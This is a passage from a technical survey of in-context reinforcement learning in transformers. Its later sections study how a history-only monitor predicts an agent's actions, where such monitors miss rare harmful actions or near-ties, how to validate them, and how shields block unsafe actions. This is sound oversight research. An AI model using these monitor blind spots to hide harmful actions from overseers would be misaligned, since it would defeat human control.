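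The one-layer case is less informative. The starting estimate is zero, so the next state's value contributes nothing and the whole computation reduces to

$$w_1=\frac{1}{n}\,C\sum_j R_{j+1}\phi_j,$$

where $C$ sets the step size. A single regression step that predicts only the immediate reward gives the same result. Two different weight settings compute it, and training found the one that leaves out the next-state part. Networks with two, three or four layers learned the full version.

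These experiments involve no exploration, because the policy is fixed and the network outputs a value instead of an action. The later networks of Liang and Lai update a policy, but an ε-greedy program outside the network does the exploring.

### A temporal-difference signal in Llama

Because nobody has hand-built weights to compare with a large language model's, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, searched the activations of Llama 3 70B for signs of temporal difference (TD) learning. In their main task, choosing left or right led to one of two states, where a second left-or-right choice earned a reward. Llama played 100 runs of 30 episodes each. Q-learning, which updates action values with TD errors, fitted Llama's choices better than a version that considered only immediate rewards (negative log-likelihoods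 of 2,729 and 2,864, where lower is better).

Each activation vector in Llama has 8,192 entries, and a single concept may be spread over many of them. For each of the model's 80 blocks, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of learned features, with only a few active at once. One feature in block 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD errors of the Q-learning model. Setting it to zero made Llama play significantly worse and less like a Q-learner. Holding it at −10 weakened the correlation of later features with both action values and TD errors.

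These interventions are better evidence than the correlation, which accounts for only about a third of the variance and was the highest among many features. As a control, the researchers also removed the feature in block 34 with the lowest correlation, and Llama's choices did not become less like Q-learning. This control is weak because such a feature may rarely be active, in which case removing it would change little. A fairer control would be an equally active feature unrelated to TD errors.

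Similar features mattered in two other tasks. When Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents in a 5 by 5 grid, removing four features with correlations of at least 0.75 made its predictions much worse, while removing control features barely affected them. The other task was to predict the next node in a random walk on a graph, with no rewards. Removing one TD-like feature reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The features may therefore help with prediction in general, including prediction of rewards.

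The study provides little evidence about exploration because the researchers prompted Llama to explore more at the start and replaced its choices with random ones in the first seven episodes. They also did not look for a measure of uncertainty. A UCB bonus depends on how rarely the agent has tried an action, but a TD error reflects how surprising an outcome was, so an action tried twice and one tried a hundred times can produce the same TD error.

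### What a DPT stores about past steps

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, analysed a DPT with three layers and 512-dimensional activations. They trained it on 5 by 5 grids with a hidden reward and, separately, on tree-shaped mazes. Each position appeared as a random vector that was new in every test task, so the network had to work out the layout from its context. In the grids, it earned nearly the maximum return once its context included a single reward. When the context showed only a roundabout route to the reward, it took a shorter one in over 60% of tests.

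A probe could decode each grid position's value accurately, but it did better when the researchers defined value by straight-line distance to the goal instead of by the number of moves. For example, a goal three squares across and three down is 4.2 squares away in a straight line but takes six moves to reach, while a goal four squares across is 4 squares away and takes four moves. Fang and Rajan conclude that the activations represent the grid's geometry, which a probe can turn into approximate values. In the tree mazes, value was decodable only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the whole route. The researchers did not edit the value signal itself, so their evidence that the network does not use it is indirect.

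They also tested whether the network plans a route when it chooses an action. They blocked the current position's token from attending to tokens for past steps along the route to the goal. The network still chose correctly without the middle of the route, so it does not seem to trace the path at that point. It appears to do much of the work earlier and store the results in the tokens for past steps:

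- *Grids.* By the second layer, these tokens contain decodable coordinates and the direction to the goal. Fang and Rajan suggest that the network compares the current position with the goal's and moves in that direction. Blocking second-layer attention to steps near either position made its choices worse.
- *Tree mazes.* Moving towards the root is correct at all but six of the 127 positions. Those six lie on the path from the root to the reward, where the agent has to turn left or right. The network seems to mark past steps on this path. Its final layer needed only the steps involving the current position, and its choices suffered when it could use only steps off the path.

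These strategies depend on the shape of the training tasks and match neither TD learning nor step-by-step planning. They are still compatible with posterior sampling. Once the context shows where the reward is, little uncertainty remains, so a posterior sampler would also head for it. A fixed exploratory policy collected every context, so the analysis covers how a DPT uses information it already has, but not how it searches for more.

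### Decoding counts and posteriors

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, come closer to the question of UCB. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict the choices of a UCB rule, much as AD does. The bandits had four arms and 0/1 rewards, and the rule's index was

$$\hat\mu_a+1.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln(t+1)}{n_a}}.$$

The total variation distance between the trained network's action probabilities and the rule's averaged 0.009, compared with 0.490 for an untrained network.

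A linear probe recovered each arm's pull count and reward total with a normalised error of 0.006, on a scale where always guessing the average gives about 1. On the untrained network, the probe's error was 1.000. Shuffling the rewards between histories raised the error to 0.741, which is still below 1 because the sequence of actions reveals the pull counts.

They also checked whether the decoded counts and totals changed correctly after one more pull, and found an error of only 0.008. This adds less than it seems to, because if the probe is accurate before and after the pull, the two readings must differ by the right amount, even in a network that recounts the entire history every time.

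Wu and colleagues' evidence for UCB comes from the network's action probabilities. Their probe results would fit greedy choice or Thompson sampling equally well, because both rely on the same counts and totals as UCB. The team did not probe for UCB's bonus or report any edits to the activations.

Another of their experiments shows directly how little a decoded posterior can help predict the action. The agent had to identify a hidden target and could first query tools with known error rates, but each query carried a penalty. The researchers trained one network with a reward for the final outcome and another with a reward for progress at each step. A probe recovered the posterior over the target about equally well from both, with errors of 0.021 and 0.024. They then tested both networks on 1,024 histories in which full planning and one-step lookahead lead to different actions.

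| Training reward | Agreed with full planning | Agreed with one-step lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | 88.7% | 8.1% |
| Immediate progress | 11.4% | 86.5% |

The networks contained similar information about the target but usually made opposite choices, so Wu and colleagues say that their probes do not identify a unique internal algorithm.

This experiment does concern exploration, because the agent must decide whether more information is worth querying for. Raising the number of remaining queries in the prompt from two to four shifted the outcome-trained network's action probabilities by an average total variation distance of 0.187, but the other network's by only 0.021. So only the outcome-trained network's choices depended much on later opportunities to learn. Because the researchers changed the input and not the activations, the test does not show where in the network this dependence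 arises.

### Posteriors, bonuses and randomness in AD and DPT

A limited search of papers published since September 2025 found no study locating a posterior, an uncertainty bonus or a source of randomised choice inside an AD or DPT network, though one may exist. Wu and colleagues' UCB network comes closest for AD, since its activations contain the counts from which a bonus could be computed. Fang and Rajan's DPT never had to collect its own data.

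Randomness normally enters only after the forward pass, when the action is sampled. Researchers studying a DPT that matches Thompson sampling should therefore look for the computation of each arm's probability of being the best.

A network could compute the same probability in several ways. For the record with 10 pulls of A and 2 of B, it could get 8/13 from an exact formula, by adding up over a grid of possible success rates, or from a memorised table. Two arms and at most twelve pulls allow only 1,820 combinations of successes and failures, so even a small network could store the table. If all three methods gave the same action probabilities after every history of up to twelve pulls, no behavioural test on those histories would distinguish them. The exact formula would still work after a thirteenth pull, but the table would have no entry for that history.

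## Behaviour on tasks unlike the training tasks

Testing a network on tasks unlike its training tasks can help to identify its implicit algorithm. A network that computes an exact formula can apply it to unfamiliar histories, but one that relies on memorised cases may fail on them.

### Why the guarantees stop at the training distribution

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their Theorem 6 bounds a trained network's error only on average over tasks from the training prior. The bound applies to a new set of tasks only if those tasks were common enough in training. If no task is more than $\mathcal C$ times as common in the new set as in training, and the agent follows the same rule within each task, the average error can grow by at most a factor of $\mathcal C$.

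Suppose a network is trained on bandits with success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and its average total variation distance from the target algorithm is 0.001. In the new tasks, all rates lie between 0.9 and 1, so each arm contributes a factor of 10 to $\mathcal C$. With two arms, $\mathcal C=100$ and the average distance could be as high as 0.1. With five arms, $\mathcal C=100{,}000$ and the bound is 100, which is useless because the distance cannot exceed 1. For a task that training could not produce, such as a bandit with a new noise level, $\mathcal C$ is infinite.

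UCB1 may perform badly on an unusual task, but a program can still predict its next action by calculating each arm's index from the pull counts and average rewards in the record.

A trained network can depart from the algorithm it matched in training because the training loss doesn't constrain its output on inputs that never occurred. Learned positional encodings, which Chen and colleagues used, store one vector per position, so if training records end at step 500, the vector for step 501 is untrained. An output layer built for five arms also has no output for a sixth, whereas UCB1 just computes one more index.

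### New noise levels, rewards and goals

Lee and colleagues trained their five-armed DPT only on Gaussian rewards with a standard deviation of 0.3, then tested it with other noise levels. Its regret after 500 pulls stayed low, much like Thompson sampling's, and it still chose well from fixed records. It also performed strongly in both settings when rewards were 0 or 1.

These results don't show which rule the network followed on the new tasks. The ideal DPT for the training tasks is a Thompson sampler that assumes a noise standard deviation of 0.3. Rewards of 0 or 1 can have a standard deviation of up to 0.5, so this sampler would be overconfident. If arm A has 60 successes and arm B has 50 after 100 pulls each, Thompson sampling with the correct reward model picks B about 8% of the time, while the ideal DPT picks it about 1% of the time.

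If A really is better by 0.1, this difference changes the expected regret by only 0.007 per step. A network could therefore have low regret whether it keeps its training assumptions or becomes less confident when the rewards are more scattered.

The Dark Room results are more informative about the prior. DPT, AD and RL² all did about as well on the 20 held-out goals as on the 80 training goals. A posterior sampler whose prior contained only the 80 training goals could not have done this. It would give the other 20 squares zero probability, and finding a reward on one of them would rule out every task in its prior, leaving the posterior undefined. DPT went straight to the goal when its context contained a reward there. It may have acted as if its prior covered the whole grid, or it may have learned to return to any rewarded square.

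In another version of Dark Room, the goal stays in one corner but the actions have shuffled effects, so the "left" action might move the agent up. The five actions allow 120 arrangements, and Lee and colleagues held out 20 of them. Given 100 recorded steps, DPT found the optimal policy every time and earned a return of 83, the maximum for a goal 18 moves away in a 100-step episode. When it collected its own data, it became nearly optimal within one episode. This test changes the effects of familiar actions but doesn't add new ones.

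### Shifted rewards and longer runs

Lin and colleagues had less success in early experiments, where their transformers did not generalise well to shifted reward distributions or to runs with more steps. They note that similar failures occur in other kinds of in-context learning, and leave open which algorithm the trained transformer implements.

Their experience doesn't necessarily contradict Lee and colleagues' results. Lee and colleagues tested their bandit network only on runs of 500 pulls, the same length as the training records, and the network had no positional encodings. In Lin and colleagues' framework, each token encodes its time step, so a longer run introduces time values that the network wasn't trained on.

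The reference algorithm can also change when the run is longer. In Lin and colleagues' theory, the multiplier on LinUCB's bonus depends on the total number of steps $T$. With the settings of their linear-bandit experiment, and with the noise's standard deviation used in place of its bound, the multiplier is about 12 for $T=200$ and 14 for $T=2{,}000$. A network that had learned the 200-step version perfectly would explore slightly too little in a 2,000-step task, but this difference seems too small to explain a serious failure.

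*Universal priors* (2026) suggests a more systematic way in which behaviour could change with length. It studies empirical Bayes estimation, in which the transformer estimates many unknown quantities from noisy observations and uses the whole set to infer the distribution behind them. On inputs longer than those in training, the experiments fit Bayesian inference with an $\alpha$-posterior,

$$p_\alpha(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\,p(D\mid\theta)^\alpha.$$

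If $\alpha$ is below 1, each observation counts for less than it should. At $\alpha=1/2$, 60 successes in 100 pulls count only as much as 30 in 50 should. A Thompson sampler with this posterior would pick arm B in the earlier example about 16% of the time instead of 8%, so it would explore too much. The experiments involved estimation, not exploration, so we don't know whether a DPT's exploration changes in this way.

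### Rewards that change during a task

The shifts discussed so far happen before the task begins. In a non-stationary task, the rewards or other rules change while the agent is acting, so part of its context goes out of date. Run and Ding describe this as a problem of deciding which evidence is still valid. A change can be sudden or gradual, and visible or hidden. If the old conditions return, old evidence can become useful again.

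Suppose arm A has succeeded on 80 of 100 pulls and arm B on 2 of 10, and then their success rates swap. The agent pulls A another 100 times and succeeds 20 times. Thompson sampling for a fixed task would then use A's full record of 100 successes in 200 pulls and choose B with a probability of about 4%. If the context holds only the last 50 steps, which contain 10 successes in 50 pulls of A and no pulls of B, the same rule would choose B with a probability of 79%.

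A short context can therefore help an agent recover from a change. But it can also make the agent repeat exploration unnecessarily when the task is fixed, as the AD transformer of Ma and colleagues did when meaningless steps filled its context. Bandit algorithms designed for changing rewards control this tradeoff by discounting old rewards, using a sliding window, or restarting when they detect a change. A network with a fixed context length always has a sliding window, even if the task doesn't suit one.

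Run and Ding argue that held-out tasks and longer prompts, which many current evaluations use, cannot show whether an agent recovers from a change. They recommend measuring how quickly it recovers, how sensitive it is to outdated context, and its dynamic regret, which compares each choice with the best action at that moment. They cite studies of lifelong and continual in-context reinforcement learning from 2024 and 2025 as a start, but say the field still lacks a shared reporting standard.

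These measures would show whether an agent adapts, but not which rule it follows. In the example, an agent could return to B because it detected the change, because its old evidence dropped out of the context, or because it occasionally picks a random arm whether or not anything has changed. Giving the network the same 50 recent steps with and without the older record would isolate the effect of losing the old evidence.

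### Few training tasks or many

The number of training tasks also affects how a network handles new ones. A network trained on few tasks can lower its loss by memorising them and identifying the current one. When there are many, it may be easier to learn a rule for the whole distribution the tasks came from.

Memorising and generalising predictors can both be Bayesian. A memorising predictor's prior contains only the training tasks, while a generalising predictor's prior covers the full task distribution. Suppose a DPT trains on just two bandits. Arms A and B have success rates of 0.7 and 0.3 in the first bandit, and 0.4 and 0.8 in the second. The table compares Thompson sampling under the two priors.

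| Record | Probability of A, memorising | Probability of A, generalising |
|---|---|---|
| A 6 of 10, B 1 of 2 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| A 90 of 100, B 80 of 100 | below 0.0001 | 0.97 |

The two predictors nearly agree on the short record but make opposite choices on the long one. Neither training task has success rates close to 0.9 and 0.8, but the task in which B is better fits the long record more than 20,000 times as well as the other. The memorising predictor therefore picks B with near certainty, even though A has done better. It would be the better predictor on the training tasks.

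Raventós and colleagues (2023) studied this choice in linear regression, where a transformer predicts a number from examples in its context. With few training tasks, their transformers behaved like the memorising predictor, which averages the training tasks' weight vectors according to how well each fits the examples. Above a certain number of tasks, they behaved more like ridge regression, the generalising predictor for this problem. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect of task diversity in linear regression, in classification, and in a task where the network estimates the mix of balls in an urn.

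They also found that, with an intermediate number of tasks, a network can first generalise and then shift towards memorising as training continues. Wider feed-forward layers led to more memorising. Raventós and colleagues claimed that with many tasks, longer training only brings a transformer closer to the generalising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this because they still saw a slow drift towards memorising in the urn task.

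Laskin and colleagues' Key-to-Door experiments suggest that task diversity matters in reinforcement learning too. But they measured only reward, so their results do not show whether the networks trained on few tasks were following a memorising predictor.

Even Lee and colleagues' large bandit training set does not rule out memorising. They generated 100,000 tasks and set aside a fifth for validation, leaving 80,000 for training. If a test record contains 100 pulls of each arm, it determines each mean reward to within about 0.03. On average, only about two training tasks would have mean rewards within 0.06 of a given task's on all five arms. A perfect memoriser would therefore be nearly certain which arm was best, even if the top two were almost tied, while a generalising Thompson sampler would still alternate between them. Histories of this length with a near-tie between the top two arms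 would distinguish the two.

### Predicting a transformer from a mixture

Wurgaft and colleagues went further and predicted the transformers' outputs without using their weights. If $M$ is the memorising predictor's output and $G$ the generalising predictor's, their formula is

$$\hat h=\sigma(\eta)\,M+\big(1-\sigma(\eta)\big)\,G,$$

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

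Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns $\eta$ into a weight between 0 and 1. $N$ is the number of training steps, and $\Delta L$ is how much the generalising predictor's loss on the training tasks exceeds the memorising predictor's. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, estimated by compressing the code and data each one needs. More training favours memorising. The complexity penalty favours generalising, because the memorising predictor has to store every training task and so becomes more complex as the number of tasks rises.

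The researchers fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the outputs of some of the trained networks, then used the formula to predict the outputs of others. Across 72 sets of conditions that varied network width, context length and task dimension, the average $R^2$ was 0.97 in linear regression. The formula's average agreement with the network was 0.92 in classification, and the average rank correlation was 0.97 in the urn task.

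This is strong evidence that an outsider can predict a transformer's outputs from a small set of reference algorithms. But all three tasks were supervised, so the network's answers did not affect the data it received next. In a bandit, a small error in an early action probability can change the rest of the history. Wurgaft and colleagues also limited their predictions to sequences like those in training, and they call extending them to other sequences an important next step.

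The two-bandit example shows why that extension could be difficult. Suppose a network gives the memorising predictor a weight of 0.3, but someone estimates it as 0.4. On the short record, this error raises the predicted probability of A by less than 0.01, from 0.64 to 0.65 after rounding. On the long record, it lowers the prediction from 0.68 to 0.58. An estimated weight that looks accurate on ordinary histories can therefore produce much larger errors on unusual ones, even if the mixture formula still holds.

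### Regret and action probabilities under shift

The main experiments on AD and DPT networks measured different things for different shifts.

| Shift | Study | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Good arms in new positions | Laskin and colleagues | Reward |
| New noise levels, 0/1 rewards | Lee and colleagues | Regret and quality of the chosen arm |
| New goals, new action effects | Lee and colleagues | Return |
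| Shifted rewards, longer runs | Lin and colleagues | General performance |
| Sorted histories, replaced rewards | Chen and colleagues | Action probabilities |

Only the last row concerns action probabilities, and that test changed the histories, not the tasks. The evidence on new noise levels, reward types, goals and action effects covers only performance.

Lee and colleagues' test with 0/1 rewards could fill part of this gap. After each pull, a researcher could compare the network's action probabilities with those of two Thompson samplers, one that assumes Gaussian noise of 0.3 and one that uses the correct reward model. When two arms have been pulled 100 times each, with 60 successes on one and 50 on the other, the samplers' action probabilities differ by about 0.07 in total variation distance. If the network stayed close to the Gaussian sampler, it would be applying the rule it learned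 in training outside the training distribution. If it stayed close to neither sampler, its low regret would have to come from some other rule.

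## Predicting the next action from the interaction history

How well a monitor can predict an agent's next action depends first on what the monitor can access. If it has a copy of the network's weights and the exact input, it can run the forward pass and read off the next-action distribution without knowing whether the network resembles Thompson sampling, UCB or neither. If it has only the interaction history, it needs a reference algorithm, and its predictions are only as good as that algorithm's match with the network.

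### A monitor with the weights

To compute the correct action probabilities, the monitor must run the forward pass on the exact input the model received. That input can differ from the recorded history, because the program may drop old steps from the context, rescale rewards or add targets set by an operator. If the monitor also has the random seed the program uses for sampling, it can predict the action itself and not just its probability.

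Knowing the implicit algorithm could still save time. UCB1 needs a few operations per arm, whereas a transformer uses all its weights at each step. The saving is trivial for a bandit network with 50,000 weights, but it could matter for a large network that the monitor has to run at every step.

Knowing the algorithm could also explain the prediction. After 6 successes in 10 pulls of arm A and 1 in 2 of arm B, a forward pass might show that the agent will pull B without showing why. If an overseer knows that the network follows UCB1, they can tell that the agent will pull B because B has been tried so few times, and that three failures in a row would send the agent back to A. Someone with the weights could learn this by editing the history and rerunning the network, but only for the edits they tried.

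Knowing that an agent's choices depend only on each arm's pull count and total reward probably helps most with forecasts many steps ahead. With two arms and rewards of 0 or 1, each step has four possible outcomes, so the next ten steps can unfold in $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$ ways. These reduce to 286 combinations of counts and totals, and the monitor can compute the probability of each one exactly. Without that knowledge, it can sample some of the million sequences, which works well for common outcomes but badly for rare ones. Either calculation also needs a model of the rewards. The shortcut would be only approximate for the DPTs that Chen and colleagues trained, because they were sensitive to more than counts and totals.

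Knowing the agent's rule can also help an overseer predict its long-run behavior. UCB1 eventually returns to every available arm, however poor its past rewards, so an overseer can predict that a UCB1 agent will pull a harmful arm again if it stays available.

### What a history-only monitor has to know

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) describes an interactive learner by a state that summarises the history, a rule for updating that state, a decision rule that turns the state into action probabilities, and a set of legal actions. A reference algorithm has to specify all of these. For Thompson sampling in a bandit with 0/1 rewards, the state is the number of successes and failures for each arm, but the decision rule also depends on the prior, which the name "Thompson sampling" does not specify.

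On the twelve-pull record, Thompson sampling with uniform priors picks A with probability 8/13, or about 0.62. Now suppose that every training task had one arm that paid out 90% of the time and one that paid out 10% of the time, with either arm equally likely to be the good one. Each success of A then multiplies the odds that A is the good arm by 9, and each failure divides them by 9. For B it is the other way round. The record contains six successes and four failures of A, and one of each for B, so the odds are

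$$9^{\,6-4-1+1}=81\ \text{to}\ 1.$$

Thompson sampling now picks A with probability 81/82, or about 0.99. Both agents are exact Thompson samplers with the same history, but the total variation distance between their action distributions is 0.37.

Other missing details can change the prediction just as much. Each row below changes one detail but uses the same record. Thompson sampling has uniform priors unless otherwise noted, and in the last row A's four failures are the four most recent pulls.

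| Detail | First version | Second version | Probability of A, first and second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | UCB1 | Thompson sampling | 0 and 0.62 |
| Task prior | Uniform success rates | One arm at 0.9, one at 0.1 | 0.62 and 0.99 |
| Temperature of softmax UCB1 | $\tau=1$ | $\tau=0.1$ | 0.32 and below 0.001 |
| Sampling rule | Sample from the output | Take the most probable action | 0.62 and 1 |
| Context length | All twelve pulls | Last four pulls | 0.62 and 0.17 |

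If the developer does not disclose these details, the monitor can try to estimate them by fitting models to recorded choices. But different combinations of prior and sampling rule can give the same prediction on one history. For example, a Thompson sampler with uniform priors also picks A with probability 81/82 here if its program raises the action probabilities to the power 9.35 and rescales them. After a single failure of A and no pulls of B, however, it picks A about 0.15% of the time, while the sampler with the 0.9 and 0.1 prior picks A 10% of the time. The monitor therefore needs records from varied histories before relying on an estimated prior or sampling rule.

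Some agents also receive inputs that never appear in the interaction history. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have to earn reward while keeping the cost of each episode within a budget. The operator chooses the budget, and the network receives it as an input along with the history. The paper's main method, SCARED, trains a network by reinforcement learning with a penalty for exceeding the budget. Raising the budget made the same network explore more aggressively and earn more reward, with no change to its weights. A monitor that had the full history but not the budget could not distinguish caution caused by a low budget from caution caused by the algorithm.

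### Randomness and near-ties

Even if we know exactly which algorithm an agent follows, we can't predict a random action with certainty. For an agent that follows Thompson sampling with uniform priors, the best guess on the twelve-pull record is A, and that guess will be wrong 38% of the time. Studying the history further would not improve the guess, because the program makes the random draw after the forward pass. Prediction gets easier as evidence accumulates and the probability of choosing one arm approaches 1, but it stays hard while two arms look equally good.

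UCB selects a single action, so a perfect reference would always predict it correctly. But a tiny error in the scores can reverse the prediction. Suppose A has 6 successes in 10 pulls and B has 5 in 9. UCB1 scores A at 1.367 and B at 1.364, so it picks A. A network that computes the same scores with an error of 0.002 in each may pick B instead. The total variation distance between the two action distributions would then be 1 rather than 0, even though the network has learned the formula almost perfectly.

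Softmax UCB removes the jump, but near a tie its prediction depends heavily on the temperature. With these scores, A's probability is 0.95 at $\tau=0.001$ and 0.57 at $\tau=0.01$. Regret comparisons rarely reveal mistakes at near-ties, but they can matter a great deal to an overseer if one of the actions is harmful in a way the reward does not measure.

### From prediction error to risk

Suppose a reference algorithm gives a harmful action a probability of 1%, and its total variation distance from the network's real distribution is at most 0.05 on the current history. That distance limits the error for every event, so the harmful action's true probability can be anywhere between 0 and 6%. If the same figures held at each of 100 independent steps, the chance of at least one harmful action would be

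$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

according to the reference, but it could be as high as

$$1-0.94^{100}\approx 99.8\%.$$

The problem is worse for actions that the reference predicts will be rarer. If the reference gives an action a 1 in 10,000 chance at each step, it predicts a 1% chance that the action will occur at least once in 100 steps. With the same distance of 0.05, the true chance could be 99.4%. To guarantee a true chance below 2%, the distance would have to be no more than about 0.0001.

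A limit on the ratio between the network's and the algorithm's probabilities would be much more useful than a limit on their difference. Lin and colleagues prove such a limit for the transformer they built by hand to compute soft LinUCB. If the logarithms of the probabilities differ by at most 0.05, an action that soft LinUCB takes 1% of the time has a probability of at most 1.05% in the network. Their result for Thompson sampling limits only how far a probability can fall below the algorithm's. With the same tolerance, a 1% action could rise to 5.8%, because every other arm's probability could fall slightly and that one arm could gain the total. An overseer worried about harmful actions needs a limit on how far a probability can rise above the algorithm's, and needs it for the trained network.

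These calculations also assume that the limit holds on the current history. An average over many histories, such as the one in Lin and colleagues' Theorem 6, does not justify that assumption. A network could match the reference exactly on 95% of histories and take the harmful action with certainty on the other 5%, and its average distance from the reference would still be just under 0.05. The average alone would not show which kind of history the agent was in, so it would give no useful limit on the risk at the next step.

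A low average limits how common large errors can be. Wu and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.009 between their transformer and the UCB rule it had learned from. At most 18% of the histories they averaged over can have a distance of 0.05 or more, since a larger share would push the average above 0.009. The real share may be far smaller, but we can't tell from the average alone.

An average can also limit the risk over a large number of complete runs. The chance that the network takes a harmful action at some point in a run exceeds the reference's chance by at most

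$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\left[\mathrm{TV}_t\right],$$

where $\mathrm{TV}_t$ is the total variation distance at step $t$ and the average is over histories that the reference would generate. This does not require the steps to be independent. But at an average of 0.009 per step, 100 steps add up to 0.9, which is almost no restriction. Keeping the extra risk below one percentage point would take an average of 0.0001.

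### Validating a reference algorithm

The obvious test is the reference's log loss on the agent's choices in new runs. A lower loss means better predictions, but the loss also depends on how random the agent is. On the twelve-pull record, even a perfect prediction of a Thompson sampler with uniform priors has an expected loss of 0.666, and a much worse prediction of a more predictable agent could have the same loss. The test therefore works well for comparing two references on the same choices, but less well for deciding whether either is accurate enough.

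The loss is also insensitive to errors in the probabilities of rare actions. If the reference assigns a harmful action a probability of 1% and the true probability is 2%, the error adds only 0.004 to the expected loss at each step. Yet over 100 independent steps, the reference would put the chance of at least one harmful action at 63%, when the true chance is 87%.

Calibration tests rare actions more directly. A researcher collects all the steps at which the reference gave the action a probability of about 1% and counts how often the agent took it. If the reference is accurate, the agent should take the action about 100 times in 10,000 independent steps, and the count should usually fall between 80 and 120. Rarer actions require more steps to produce the same number of occurrences. To show with 95% confidence that an action's probability is below one in 1,000, the researcher needs about 3,000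 independent steps in which the agent never takes it.

This can be done in a simulator, where the harmful action has no real consequences. A developer who has the weights can instead read the action's probability directly. One forward pass is enough to distinguish 1% from 6% on a given history, while counting actions would take many runs. Developers could therefore use the weights to validate a reference before giving it to a monitor that will have only the history.

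Good calibration, like a good average, can hide large errors on some histories. Suppose an agent takes the harmful action 10% of the time on one tenth of the histories and never on the rest. A reference that always predicts 1% is then perfectly calibrated. Researchers should check groups of histories separately and look at the largest errors as well as the average.

Ordinary runs will contain few of the histories on which a reference is most likely to fail, so researchers have to create them. Chen and colleagues' sorted histories and replaced rewards suit this purpose because, as they point out, their tests need only the network's action predictions. For validation, though, researchers should measure the total variation distance on each altered history, because signed changes can cancel when averaged. The test set should also include near-ties, runs longer than those in training, and histories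 that the reference would never produce. Another possible design comes from Moeini and colleagues, who placed most goals and obstacles in their navigation tasks near the centre of the map in training and near the edges in testing, so that an agent could not succeed merely by interpolating between familiar tasks.

Testing has to continue after deployment, since the agent may meet conditions that nobody tried. One way is to choose an alternative predictor $q$ in advance and compare it with the reference $p$ as the actions arrive:

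$$M_n=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{q(a_t\mid D_{t-1})}{p(a_t\mid D_{t-1})}.$$

If the actions follow $p$, the chance that $M_n$ ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitor runs. It is therefore reasonable to stop relying on the reference if $M_n$ reaches 20.

For harmful actions, this signal may come too late. Suppose the reference gives such an action a 1% probability at every step, while the alternative correctly gives it 6%. $M_n$ then takes about fifty steps to reach 20, during which the agent takes about three harmful actions on average. Ordinary choices can reveal an error sooner. If the reference uses uniform priors but the agent has the 0.9 and 0.1 prior, about seven choices from histories like the twelve-pull record would be enough.

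The monitor also needs a fallback for when the alarm goes off. It could run a forward pass if the weights are available, hold each action until a person approves it, or restrict the agent to a short list of safe actions. The fallback should also start without waiting for an alarm if the history lies outside the range the developers tested.

### Shields that block actions

Some safeguards work without predicting the agent's next action. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) defines a shield as a function that labels every state-action pair as safe or unsafe. The method sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and rescales the others. If no safe action remains, a default policy takes over. A harmful action that the shield labels unsafe therefore has zero probability, whether the agent would have chosen it 1% or 6% of the time.

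The shield needs a good model of the environment rather than of the agent. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates a formal model of a grid world and computes the risk of every action in every state. In one example, the agent has to cross slippery ground without sliding into lava. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001, which keeps the agent some distance from the lava. Because the calculation covers what may happen after the action, the shield can block a move that is harmless in itself but leads towards danger. An error in the model can cause the shield to allow dangerous actions or block the best safe one.

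*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) distinguishes two designs. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield lets the agent choose and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. Because a post-posed shield blocks unsafe actions after the agent chooses them, it also shows how often the agent attempts them. Those attempts could be used to calibrate a history-only monitor on rare actions.

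Replacing actions complicates the history that an in-context agent learns from. If the program records the replacement, the history may contain choices that the agent's source algorithm would never have made, such as a pull of A when UCB1 would have pulled B. If it records the original choice with the replacement's reward, the agent gets false information about the blocked action. A reference algorithm for a shielded agent therefore has to include both the shield and how the program records its interventions.

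An in-context learner also gains no evidence against an action that the shield never lets it try. Suppose arm A has 6 successes in 10 pulls and a shield has always blocked arm B. Without the shield, Thompson sampling with uniform priors would pull B next with probability 5/12, or about 0.42. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found a similar problem in agents that learn by updating their weights. Agents trained behind a shield, without feedback about blocked actions, did not learn the safety constraints. After the shield was removed, these agents committed more violations than agents trained without one.

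### Algorithm Distillation with a cost budget

To make an in-context learner itself respect a safety limit, Moeini and colleagues adapted AD by training a transformer on the learning histories of a safe reinforcement-learning algorithm. This network, Safe AD, receives the interaction history, a target for future reward and the cost it may still incur. In their grid world with hidden obstacles, it learned to earn more reward at lower cost, though more slowly than SCARED. In a task with a simulated four-legged robot, its costs rose over successive episodes while its return fell.

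In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) changed both the training data and how the agent acts after training. They replaced the source algorithm with a teacher program that first searches for the hidden task, exploring more when more of the budget remains. After its first reward or cost, depending on the environment, the teacher switches to an expert policy that uses what it has found.

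This teacher is an unusually good candidate for a reference algorithm because it uses only information that the network also receives. In the grid world, for example, it follows the shortest known path on which it has observed no cost. A monitor given the budget could run the teacher on the agent's history to compute the teacher's next action.

Two features of the training would make that prediction inexact. The researchers mixed histories from strong and weak experts, so the ideal network has to infer from earlier actions which expert it is copying. The reward target matters too. During training, the target was the reward that actually followed in the episode, so it carries information about which action the teacher took. If $g$ is the target, $H$ the history and $B$ the remaining budget, Bayes' rule gives the ideal network as

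$$\pi(a\mid H,B,g)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm T}(a\mid H,B)\;P(g\mid H,B,a),$$

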